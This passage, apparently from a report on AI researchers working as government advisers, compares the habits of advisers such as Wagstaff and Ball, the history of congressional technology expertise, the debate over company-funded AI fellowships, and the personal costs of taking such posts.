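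Some people have moved between these jobs. Nitarshan Rajkumar advised Britain's technology secretary and helped found the institute, then became a vice-chair for the EU code.

### Which changes recur

These advisers worked in very different places, so a habit that several of them describe deserves more trust than one mentioned in a single interview.

| Change | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Start from something the official already wants to do | Wagstaff and Ball |
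| Learn which agency has which power | Booth and Ball |
| Bring a text that other people can edit | Wagstaff, Ball and the drafts of the EU code |
| See people in person | Wagstaff and Ball |
| Accept a smaller measure | The later history of Wagstaff's bill, and the EU code |
| Attach a deadline or a public event | Ball |
| Finish the research before taking the job | Ball, though Wagstaff's experience was different |

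The strongest case is for bringing a draft. Doing so also fits what congressional staffers asked of the AI safety researcher who met them in 2023. A draft gives people something to change, and whoever wrote it usually gets to answer the objections.

An adviser who starts from what the official wants may have to set aside their own main concern for the whole job if the official doesn't care about it, or raise it only when an event makes it relevant. Kelly chose from Wagstaff's own list, so she still decided what he could pick. Ball began with a president whose stated goal was American dominance in AI and looked for measures that served it.

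Wagstaff and Ball both recommend dealing with officials in person. Wagstaff tells researchers to write a one-page brief and, ideally, deliver it by hand. Ball says people in the White House gain influence by being present and useful when someone needs an answer immediately. A researcher in another city can't easily do that, which is the best argument for fellowships.

Nobody here describes accepting a smaller measure as a deliberate strategy. Wagstaff's fellowship had ended before the senators removed her national strategy and the funding. Had she still been there, she could have argued for keeping them, and she might have succeeded or lost the support of Young and Schatz. A partial measure is worth accepting if it makes the next step easier. An unfunded campaign could do that by giving the Commerce Department some experience, or it could fail and persuade Congress that literacy campaigns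 don't work.

Wagstaff and Ball differ most on whether there is time to think. Ball, who had about three months for more than 90 recommendations, says there isn't. Wagstaff started with a blank page and spent months developing a single bill. Congressional offices may be better places than the White House to develop an idea, at least a small idea.

### Who supplies the expertise

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that its own experts could study technology at the request of committee chairs. Transformer describes work that ranged from quick answers to long studies costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office's reports usually set out several policy options and their likely effects without recommending one. Critics complained that the studies often took too long. Newt Gingrich's Republicans abolished the office as part of a push for smaller government.

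Part of its work has since moved to the Government Accountability Office, which checks how federal agencies perform. A science and technology team there has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. Kevin Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Fellowships fill some of the gap. TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists in congressional offices, and its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 who started in 2026. Wagstaff counts 36 AAAS fellows in Congress, from all the sciences, for about 90 openings. Together the programmes supply about 50 fellows, many of whom don't work on AI, to a legislature with 535 voting members.

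The shortage of AI researchers in government seems to be due mainly to a lack of paid places rather than a lack of interest. Stanford HAI reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into public service, but the six AI fellowships of 2023 drew 130 applicants, and Wood (2025) reports that more than 230 people competed for six places in a later round. Offices also want more fellows than they get. However, some of the applicants may not have been suitable.

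### The argument over funding

In a late 2023 article archived by Political Emails, POLITICO reported that money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and IBM was helping to pay the salaries of the six AAAS fellows. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, told POLITICO that he had given AAAS the idea and helped find the money. Two of the fellows worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who were running the AI Insight Forums with Schumer. Both senators also had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supports a lot of AI safety research.

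Critics worry that a fellow may go easy on the companies that fund the fellowship, or let a philanthropist's concerns shape which risks to stress, without anyone asking them to. The public record gives only weak evidence either way. Wagstaff's bill placed no requirements on AI companies, but Booth wanted to let a mortgage regulator examine the technology companies that supply banks, which those companies might well resist. The forums led to a roadmap that technology companies welcomed, but it left out extinction, which many people in AI safety would have wanted included. The senators had plenty of other advice, so neither outcome shows that a fellow changed the text.

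Influence could also work through whom a programme selects or what a fellow never brings up, and reading bills would not reveal either. Publishing each fellow's funders would at least let the office and outsiders consider the funding when they judge the advice.

Transformer reports that Kosar replied to the critics by saying privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. He objects more to Congress depending on them when it could hire the experts itself. Britain's institute shows that a government can hire such experts if it pays more than usual, but the institute's staff work for ministers, not Parliament, so legislators there still depend on others for advice.

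### What it costs the researcher

Spending a year in government takes researchers away from their research. Wagstaff left her teaching position temporarily, and Booth served before starting as an assistant professor. Universities often give little credit for such work, as the security researchers whom Usman and colleagues interviewed also found. A bill carries its sponsors' names, so the person who drafted it can't claim credit for it as they would for a paper.

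Advisers also lose the freedom to develop ideas in public. Before he joined the White House, Ball could publish an idea, let readers attack it and then change his mind. His interviewer at Statecraft recalled him saying on another podcast that working in public is very hard inside the federal government, where the nearest equivalent is a formal request for comments. This could be the hardest change for a researcher used to posting preprints and getting corrections within days. It also makes mistakes more likely, because fewer outsiders see a proposal before it becomes policy.

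Researchers who become advisers also give up some independence. Ball says the White House personnel office tests whether candidates can predict and explain the president's position on an issue he has never discussed with them. This is reasonable to ask of someone who will act for the president, but it is nearly the opposite of what universities ask, and other researchers may later wonder whether a former adviser's views are still their own. Staff at the British institute give up less because they can publish much of their research, though they still answer to ministers.

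Ball suspected that people who stay longer in an administration start to guard their positions. If he had stayed, he thought, in two years he might have refused to listen to a newcomer with a good idea because he saw a competitor.
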